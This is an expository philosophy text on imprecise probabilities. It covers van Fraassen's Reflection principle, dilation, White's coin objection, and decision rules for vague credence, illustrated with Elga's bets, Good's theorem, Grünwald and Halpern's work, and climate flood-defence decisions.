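The person with the coin can foresee that their opinion will become vaguer. Van Fraassen's 1995 paper states a principle for foreseen changes of opinion, General Reflection, which he worded to cover people with vague probabilities. It says that a person's present opinion about an event must lie in the range spanned by the opinions that, as far as they can now tell, they may have about it at a given later time. The lower end of this range is the supremum of the numbers the person is sure will be below their later probability, and the upper end is the infimum of the numbers they are sure will be above it.

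His argument for it concerns a weather forecaster, Piero, who gives a forecast at 6 p.m. and updates it at 8 a.m. using data from the night. Piero has written his procedures in a manual. Suppose he announces a 50% chance of rain, but according to the manual, the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in. The procedures are clearly flawed, even before anyone knows whether it will rain.

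Van Fraassen uses simplified forecasts to show what is wrong. The forecaster announces "rain" if his probability is above 2/3, "no rain" if it is below 1/3, and "some chance of rain" otherwise. If he is good, his definite announcements are usually true, and it rains on between a third and two-thirds of the days when he announces some chance of rain. Suppose that on 100 days he announces rain in the evening but only some chance of it in the morning. Either the evening announcements are false more than a third of the time, or rain follows the morning ones more than two-thirds of the time. A good forecaster could have such a run by bad luck, but here the procedures guarantee it. Listeners also no longer have a reason to treat the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. The argument does not involve bets, which van Fraassen no longer regarded as a good basis for the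 principle.

He applies the principle to expectations as well as probabilities, which makes it stricter. Suppose that in the evening a precise forecaster gives rain 0.3, snow 0.3 and dry 0.4. In the morning they will be either 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Each evening probability lies between its two possible morning values. But a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and loses $20 if it snows has an expectation of −$3 in the evening and −$2 on either morning.

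For a single function and finitely many worlds and possible posteriors, General Reflection holds for every expectation exactly when the present function is a weighted average of the functions the person may come to have (the spanning criterion). If it is such an average, each of its expectations is the same weighted average of the later expectations, and so lies within their range. If it isn't, a flat boundary separates it from all the later functions, and that boundary corresponds to a quantity, like the ticket, whose present expectation is outside the range. Conditionalizing on the answer to a question always satisfies the criterion, with the probabilities of the answers as weights.

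Ulysses is the obvious counterexample to General Reflection. He expects that while he hears the sirens he will think steering towards the rocks will bring happiness, an opinion he now rejects. Van Fraassen replies with a dilemma, illustrated by a scientist whose team has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. The scientist isn't a materialist, but will have this deficiency for the next five years. If the scientist will still be able to manage their opinions, they should commit themselves to changing their mind only for good reasons, rather than predict their conversion as they might predict grey hair. If the deficiency will leave them unable to manage their opinions, what they later say will not express a genuine opinion, and General Reflection does not apply to it.

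The first half of the dilemma follows the model of Moore's paradox. "I shall manage my opinion rationally, and it will go wrong in this particular direction" might turn out to be true, but nobody can coherently endorse both parts of it. The second half is less secure, since it is hard to deny that a person's confidence after several drinks is an opinion, and van Fraassen admits that there is a slippery slope. The coin case avoids this issue because nothing impairs the person's judgement and they change their opinion by the rule they endorse.

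### Does dilation violate Reflection?

The coin case satisfies General Reflection because the later range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9, which includes 1/2. No case of dilation can violate the principle, because by definition each new range contains the old one. Each probability function in the set also satisfies the spanning criterion, since half of q plus half of 1 − q is 1/2.

Dilation does violate a stronger principle, that if you are sure what your range for a proposition will be, you should already have that range. The person is sure that their range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9, but their probability for heads is now exactly 1/2. Van Fraassen comes close to endorsing this principle in *The Day of the Dolphins* (2005), where he writes that anyone who is sure they will hold a particular opinion must hold it now, but the passage assumes precise probabilities.

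Later in the same paper, he recommends moving to a vaguer opinion in a case where the change is foreseen. He imagines a couple who agree to hold all their opinions in common after their wedding. One gives reincarnation a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99. If they agreed on 0.5, each would now be certain of later holding a probability that differs from their present one, which violates Reflection. Van Fraassen's solution is for them to "envaguen" by judging that the probability is from 0.01 to 0.99 inclusive, a range that contains both of their present opinions.

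The stronger principle also looks less attractive when one compares whole representors instead of ranges. After a match, every member of the representor gives heads and Q the same probability, so $100 tickets on the two have the same expectation. After no match, exactly one of the two tickets will pay, so together they have an expectation of $100. The range for heads is the same in both cases, but the opinions differ, and the person doesn't know which one they will have. Conditional on their having either opinion, their present probabilities agree with it completely. They therefore satisfy a principle of deferring to one's later representor as a whole. The conflict arises only if one treats the two later opinions as the same because they give heads the same range.

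Even so, the forecaster argument supports a stronger requirement than General Reflection. Suppose Piero says 50% every evening, and his manual guarantees a morning forecast of "somewhere between 10% and 90%". This satisfies General Reflection. But van Fraassen also wants forecasts to be informative, and he supposes that listeners normally prefer to wait for the morning one. Piero's listeners would do better to use the evening forecast and ignore the morning one. If predictably lowering the forecast is a flaw in a set of procedures, predictably making it useless seems to be a flaw too, though a less serious one.

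An example from *The Day of the Dolphins* helps explain why the second fault is less severe. A person about to buy a lottery ticket thinks they are likely to win, but says of each possible final digit that they would not think so if the number ended in it. Learning any of these digits would lead them to contradict their present opinion. With the coin, each answer would lead the person to withhold judgement on whether heads is as likely as tails, rather than deny it.

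General Reflection is too weak in another way, because it lets people become vaguer for no reason. Someone who plans to have totally vague opinions about everything next year satisfies it automatically. In a note to the 1995 paper, van Fraassen considers a stricter reading, on which a vague opinion accords with Reflection if it is what several precise models, each satisfying Reflection, have in common. This reading still permits the coin case, since each model's later values average to 1/2. But it forbids the couple's solution if they are certain of the wedding and will learn nothing else, because a precise model that starts at 0.01 and allows only one outcome has to stay at 0.01.

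Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They argue that moving arbitrarily from a precise state to an imprecise one is always irrational, while the opposite move can be rational. They consider it a defect that standard ways of assessing imprecise opinions by their accuracy permit both. Their conclusion does not imply that the person with the coin is irrational, because that person has learned something about the coin.

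### White's objection

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that vague opinion is itself irrational. In his version, someone who knows whether Q is true writes "Q" on one side of a fair coin and "not Q" on the other, putting the true sentence on the heads side. You cannot tell which side is heads. The coin lands with "Q" facing up, so you know it landed heads if and only if Q is true.

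White finds each of the following claims plausible. Your probability for heads started at exactly 1/2, and your opinion about Q started vague. Seeing "Q" gives you no reason to change either opinion. Since you now know that heads and Q are either both true or both false, you should have the same opinion about both. These claims cannot all be true, and White gives up the claim that your opinion about Q may be vague.

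Defenders of sets, including Joyce, reply that seeing "Q" does bear on heads, because it ties the coin to Q. The reply is convincing, and anyone with precise opinions should accept it. Someone whose probability for Q is 0.8 should change their probability for heads to 0.8 on seeing "Q". Their probability for heads should stay the same only if their probability for Q is exactly 1/2. So anyone who insists that seeing "Q" never matters to heads is assuming that opinion about Q should be precise and equal to 1/2.

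Suppose you repeat the experiment 1,000 times with different propositions, 80% of which are true. "Q" will face up in about 500 rounds, and about 400 of those coins will have landed heads. "Not Q" will face up in the other 500, with only about 100 heads. About half of all the coins land heads, which seems to favour White's view that you should keep to 1/2 in each round, but among the rounds in which you see "Q" the frequency of heads equals the proportion of true propositions. If you have no exact opinion about that proportion, you have no exact opinion about that frequency either.

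The statistician Constantinos Goutis made the related point, in a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, that conditioning reveals vagueness rather than creating it, and they agreed. Before the news, "heads and a match" and "heads and no match" each already had a probability ranging from 0.05 to 0.45. These probabilities added up to exactly 1/2 in every member of the set, much as rain-or-snow had probability exactly 1/2 in the weather example although rain and snow were each vague. The news rules out one of the two possibilities, leaving only the other's probability in the sum.

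Wasserman and Seidenfeld apply Levi's distinction between exact opinions that nobody has fully recorded and opinions that have no exact value. Further questioning can remove dilation in the first case, but in the second, which is how van Fraassen understands the representor, there is nothing left to find out. They show that a person whose opinions have no exact value will judge some gambles acceptable now but unacceptable whichever answer they learn. For example, the lowest expected profit on a $100 ticket on heads, bought for $50, falls from $0 to −$40. Many people, including Wasserman, find such reversals intolerable.

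### Would a richer model help?

A person using van Fraassen's method can try to keep their opinion about heads exact by judging in advance that heads would still be as likely as tails given a match. But each member's probability for heads given a match is q, so this judgement excludes every member except the one with q = 1/2. The person would have to give up their vague opinion about Q to keep the exact one about the coin.

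Changing the updating rule runs into the same problem. After a match, the person is certain that heads and Q have the same truth value. A rule that kept heads at 1/2 would therefore also have to set Q at 1/2, though the person has learned nothing about the river. If the rule did this after either answer, the person could foresee that their probability for Q would become exactly 1/2 while it still ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. That range does not lie within the single value 1/2, so the rule would violate General Reflection, which conditionalization satisfies here. Van Fraassen's own principle therefore favours the dilation he complains of over this change of rule.

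Changing the foundations does not remove dilation either. The theory of lower previsions starts from lower expectations and is designed to avoid incoherence and sure loss. In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, Wheeler (2021) replies to a survey of unsettling results about updating and says that this theory avoids all of them except dilation.

A different proposal is to represent opinion by a set of representors, which would at least reflect the fact that the edges of a range are seldom sharp. Suppose one representor gives Q a range from 0.1 to 0.9 and another gives it a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Both give heads exactly 1/2 at first, and after the news each gives heads the range it gave Q. The model doesn't settle how far the opinion about heads has spread, but both representors dilate. No representor can keep heads at exactly 1/2 after the news unless it gives Q exactly 1/2.

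Sarah Moss proposed in 2021 that some requirements of rationality apply to the whole set and not to each member separately. Such requirements could change which sets count as rational, and perhaps how Reflection applies to them. But as long as the model gives equivalent propositions the same range of probabilities, someone who knows that heads and Q are equivalent could not have an exact probability for heads and a vague one for Q, even with these requirements.

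Lyon's fuzzy sets can also represent a best guess, which an ordinary representor cannot. Every member assigned probability 1/2 to a match, so learning whether there was a match gives no reason to change the degrees of membership. After a match, the curve for heads is the same as the curve for Q. If that curve peaks at 1/2, the person keeps 1/2 as a best guess about the coin. If it peaks at 0.8, the best guess for heads moves to 0.8 after a match and 0.2 otherwise, as it would for someone with precise opinions. The person still loses the exact expectation of $50 but has some guidance about where to look in the range from $10 to $90.

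## Choosing an act when the members disagree

A person with a single probability function can choose whichever act has the highest expectation. A representor gives each act a range of expectations, and the ranges of rival acts often overlap. If the same act has the highest expectation in every member, the person's judgements settle the choice. If the best act differs between members, the person needs a further rule. The philosopher Jon Williamson objected that sets of probabilities therefore lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that some options really are incomparable for a person with little evidence, and that one reason to use sets is that they can represent this. This reply defends the model but does not supply a rule for choosing.

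The examples below are in dollars, and they assume that each further dollar is worth as much to the person as the last.

### Three rules and one choice

Suppose a representor gives H every probability from 0.2 to 0.7, and the person must choose one of three acts. Act f pays $100 if H is true, act g pays $100 if H is false, and act k pays $45 either way.

| Act | Lowest expectation | Highest expectation | Has the highest expectation of the three when |
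|---|---|---|---|
| f | $20 | $70 | p(H) is at least 0.5 |
| g | $30 | $80 | p(H) is at most 0.5 |
| k | $45 | $45 | never |

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines the main rules that decision theorists have proposed, including these:

- The worst-case rule, also called Gamma-maximin, selects the act whose lowest expectation is highest. Here that is k.
- E-admissibility, which comes from Levi, permits an act if at least one member gives it an expectation as high as that of every rival. It permits f and g and excludes k.
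- Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, permits an act unless some single rival has a higher expectation in every member. It permits all three.

The expectations of f and g add up to $100 in every member, so at least one of them is always worth $50 or more, and k never has the highest expectation. But f is worth less than k in members that give H a probability below 0.45, and g is worth less than k in those that give it a probability above 0.55. Maximality compares k with one rival at a time and allows a different member for each comparison, so k is permissible under that rule. If the person may toss a fair coin to decide between f and g, the toss is worth exactly $50 in every member, and k is impermissible under all three rules.

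The worst-case rule owes some of its appeal to an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule recommends both of the bets these people prefer. A $100 bet on red is worth about $33, while one on blue may be worth nothing. A $100 bet on "blue or yellow" is worth about $67, while one on "red or yellow" may be worth only $33. E-admissibility and maximality permit these choices, but they also permit the reverse ones. Some later experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than people had thought.

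The disadvantage of the worst-case rule is that it considers only the lowest expectation. With H between 0.2 and 0.7, a person following it would take $201 for certain over a ticket paying $1,000 if H is true, though the ticket's expected value may be as high as $700. If the lower probability were 0.21, they would take the ticket. So when the edge of the range is arbitrary, as it was for the fisherman who said "about three times as likely as not", the choice can be arbitrary too.

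### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for choosing with vague opinions is acceptable. In his example, a person's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers them Bet A, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, and as soon as they have decided, offers them Bet B, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming and that their opinion about H will not change in between.

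Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. If H has probability p, Bet A has an expectation of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expectation of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Anyone with an exact probability for H finds at least one of the bets favourable. But if a person's probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expectation of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If the bets are considered one at a time, E-admissibility and maximality permit this person to refuse A and then B, and so miss the guaranteed $5.

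Elga thinks it obvious that a perfectly rational person would not refuse both, though he admits that he has no further argument for this. He then considers how a defender of vague opinion might forbid it:

- The person could bet as if their probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. But then a $100 ticket on H must be worth exactly $45 to them. If the evidence is too thin to fix an exact probability, it is odd that it should fix an exact price.
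- Refusing A could narrow the person's range to 0.6 to 0.8, which would make B attractive. But on this proposal, someone who chooses to wear a rain poncho would thereby become confident of rain, and a choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
- Rationality could govern plans or whole sequences of acts, so that refusing A would commit the person to accepting B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. On one occasion she has refused A and is now considering B, and on another she is offered only B. Her opinion and the sums at stake are the same both times, so he argues that rationality cannot require her to accept B on one occasion and not on the other.

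He concludes that perfect rationality requires an exact probability for everything. His conclusion leaves open whether two perfectly rational people with the same evidence could have different exact probabilities. Levi had discussed a similar case in 1985 and accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. He thought forbidding such refusals would make judgements of probability too rigid over time.

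Chandler points out that Elga evaluates each bet as if it were the only one, although Sally knows that both are coming. If she follows the worst-case rule, she can work backwards from the second choice. If she has accepted A, then accepting B gives her $5 for certain, while refusing it leaves her with an expectation that could be as low as −$5, so she will accept. If she has refused A, then accepting B has an expectation that could be as low as −$7.50, so she will refuse and get nothing. At the first choice, accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so she accepts both bets.

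Chandler proves that someone who follows the worst-case rule accepts at least one of the two bets, whatever the range for H. If the lower probability of H is above 0.4, the lowest expectation of B is positive, so she will accept B if she has refused A. If it is 0.4 or less, the lowest expectation is at most $0 for refusing A and at least $5 for accepting it, so she accepts A. The proof assumes that she knows her own opinions, remembers her first choice, and is certain that she will make the second choice rationally and that her opinion about H will not change.

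Under the more permissive rules, Sally may refuse both bets even if she foresees the offer of B. Suppose she thinks she is as likely as not to accept B, whatever she does about A. If the probability of H is 0.8, her expected gain is $5 if she refuses A and $0 if she accepts it, so E-admissibility permits her to refuse A. If the probability of H is 0.1, B has a negative expectation, so she may then refuse B as well. Elga later acknowledged, in an erratum mentioned by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some rules for vague opinion forbid refusing both bets.

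It is awkward for the worst-case rule that Sally accepts B if she already holds A but would refuse B if it were the only bet on offer, although B adds the same amounts to her wealth in either case. Elga's remark about choices that are alike in every respect she cares about could be used to object to this. The natural reply is that she cares about her total winnings, and B removes all the uncertainty from them only if she already has A.

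Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend the permissive rules. According to the encyclopedia, they argue in their 2014 reply that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets, and that the rule Chandler relies on has counterintuitive results in other problems. They add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable. Someone might have no preference between a painting and a holiday, even if the painting came with a $100 fee. They could reasonably swap the painting for the holiday, and later swap the holiday for the painting and pay the fee, ending up $100 worse off. Few people would conclude from this that everyone must be able to rank paintings against holidays.

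Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, applies the supervaluationist reading to the bets. Every member implies that at least one of the two refusals was a mistake, but which one depends on the member. This explains well why someone who refuses both seems to have gone wrong. But it gives Sally no advice when she is considering either bet, because on this reading it is indeterminate whether she may accept it.

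Elga's case therefore counts against combining vague opinion with a permissive rule, unless one is willing to miss a sure gain occasionally. It does not show that the opinion itself should have been exact.

### When free information seems harmful

Dilation causes a different problem for someone who follows the worst-case rule. In the earlier coin example, the probability of heads started at exactly 1/2 and spread to a range from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever answer the person heard. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 for heads. Before the news, its expected profit is $10 under every member. Afterwards it ranges from −$30 to $50, so a worst-case chooser turns the ticket down and makes nothing. If they foresee this, they should be willing to pay up to $10 not to hear the news.

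The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information never lowers the expected value of a precise person's choices. His result holds for each member of the coin representor. Under the member that gives Q a probability of 0.8, the best plan is to buy the ticket after a match, for an expected profit of $40, and not to buy it otherwise. The chance to decide after the news is therefore worth $20. Under the member that gives Q a probability of 0.5, the best plan is to buy in either case, and that chance is worth $10. It is worth at least $10 under every member. The trouble arises when the person looks for the worst case again after the news. After a match, the ticket looks worst if Q has a probability of 0.1, and after no match it looks worst if Q has a probability of 0.9. The person guards against both, though no member makes the ticket a bad purchase after both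 answers.

If the person commits to buying the ticket whatever they learn, they keep the expected profit of $10. When Q has probability q, the expected profit is 100q − 40 after a match and 60 − 100q after no match. Each answer has a probability of 1/2, so the average is $10 for every q. Buying the ticket before hearing the news has the same effect. But if the person has to wait and isn't bound to the plan, they will face a purchase whose lowest expected profit is −$30. Elga thinks that if the person loses nothing they care about by breaking the plan, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Resolute choice theorists hold that it can be rational to carry out a plan because being someone who does so has advantages.

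The permissive rules let the person buy or refuse the ticket after the news, so they neither force nor prevent the loss of $10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele argued in 2016 that Good's result can be partly rescued for sets of probabilities.

Grünwald and Halpern study the conflict between the best plan before an observation and the best act after it. In their simplest example, a person must predict whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer. Every member of the representor gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3, but the representor allows any connection between Y and a signal X. Before the person sees X, the best worst-case plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, with an expected loss of 1/3. Once the person sees X, whatever its value, the probability of Y = 1 ranges from 0 to 1. The worst-case rule then recommends tossing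 a fair coin to choose the prediction, even though the person knew in advance that this would happen.

They explain the conflict as a confusion between two games against a bookie. If the bookie chooses a probability function from the set before the signal appears, the person does best to follow the original plan. If the bookie chooses after seeing the signal, the person does best to conditionalize and then apply the worst-case rule. In the example of the coin and the river, nothing resembles a bookie who can change the probability of Q after the toss, so someone who thinks of the problem as a game has a reason to keep to the original plan.

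Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for finitely many outcomes and acts, the conflict cannot arise if the set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every function that can be built from one member's probabilities for the possible answers and, for each answer, some member's probabilities conditional on that answer. The member chosen can differ from answer to answer. With a rectangular set, any plan that is best by the worst-case rule after each answer is also best beforehand. If every member gives every answer a probability above zero, any plan that is best beforehand is also best after each answer. Some sets that are not rectangular also avoid the conflict.

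The coin representor is not rectangular. One member gives heads 0.1 after a match, and another gives heads 0.1 after no match. Combining them produces a function that gives heads 0.1 from the start, which no member does. Adding all such combinations would give heads an initial range from 0.1 to 0.9. The person would then refuse the ticket both before and after the news. Their choices would be consistent over time, but only because they had given up their exact opinion about a coin they know to be fair.

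A second theorem gives a condition under which the best plan can ignore the signal. For every member of the set, there must be a member that assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of interest and makes those outcomes independent of the signal. The coin representor meets this condition, since heads always has probability 1/2 and the member with q = 1/2 makes heads independent of a match. So the best plan is to buy the ticket regardless of the signal.

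In some problems, ignoring the signal and conditionalizing on it are both worse than a third plan. Grünwald and Halpern's example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not hide it. The representor leaves open how the host chooses when neither of the other doors hides the prize. Suppose switching carries a small penalty. The best plan, judged before the host opens a door, is always to switch. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened would stay with the first door to avoid the penalty. One who conditionalizes and applies the worst-case rule would switch slightly less than half the time.

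### Acting under deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is deep when the evidence does not single out one probability function. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, considers an official who must decide how high to build flood defences. Records of past river levels are of limited use, because the climate that produced them is changing. Basic physics establishes that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but it does not establish how much rain will fall in one district decades from now, which is what the official needs to know.

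Climate scientists address such questions by running many simulations with different starting conditions, settings and models. The UK Climate Impacts Programme used this method to publish probabilities of local rainfall some seventy years ahead. Bradley thinks nobody should base decisions on such exact figures. When he was writing, only a few research groups ran large models of the global climate, and their models shared structure and computer code, so agreement between them might reflect shared errors. Modellers adjusted their settings to fit past data, but the future atmosphere will contain more greenhouse gas. Settings that fit the present climate equally well also predicted different amounts of warming. He has no such objection to weather forecasts a few days ahead, because forecasters can check those against a long record of successes and failures.

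He suggests treating the probability function from each group of simulations as one member of a representor. The official can then see which conclusions hold under every member, although all the members could contain the same error. Suppose that a flood would do $100 million of damage, that its probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.2 across the set, and that a wall would prevent the damage. The expected benefit of the wall is then between $1 million and $20 million. If the wall costs $10 million, E-admissibility and maximality permit either choice, while the worst-case rule recommends building. If it costs $500,000, building has the higher expected value under every member, so the official does not need a more exact probability. Bradley makes a similar point about tax breaks for green energy, which cost very little compared with the damage they might help to prevent.

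He concludes that in many cases the evidence will rule out only the obviously bad options, and he doubts that rationality can do more. He still prefers this to choosing the best act by a probability function that the evidence does not support, since that act may look best only because of the false precision. The long-run effects of climate policy make the choice harder, because planners do not know how well a carbon tax or a new technology would work, or how much weight to give to the interests of future generations.

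When the rules leave several acts open, Bradley proposes considering other features of the acts, including whether they can be reversed later. A government that cuts emissions now can relax the limits if the danger turns out to be small, but one that waits for better evidence cannot easily remove the gases already in the atmosphere. He also values robust acts, which turn out acceptably over a wide range of possibilities. In the example with three acts, k is the robust choice, since it pays $45 whether or not H is true. Maximality permits k, so someone could then choose it for its robustness, but E-admissibility rules it out.
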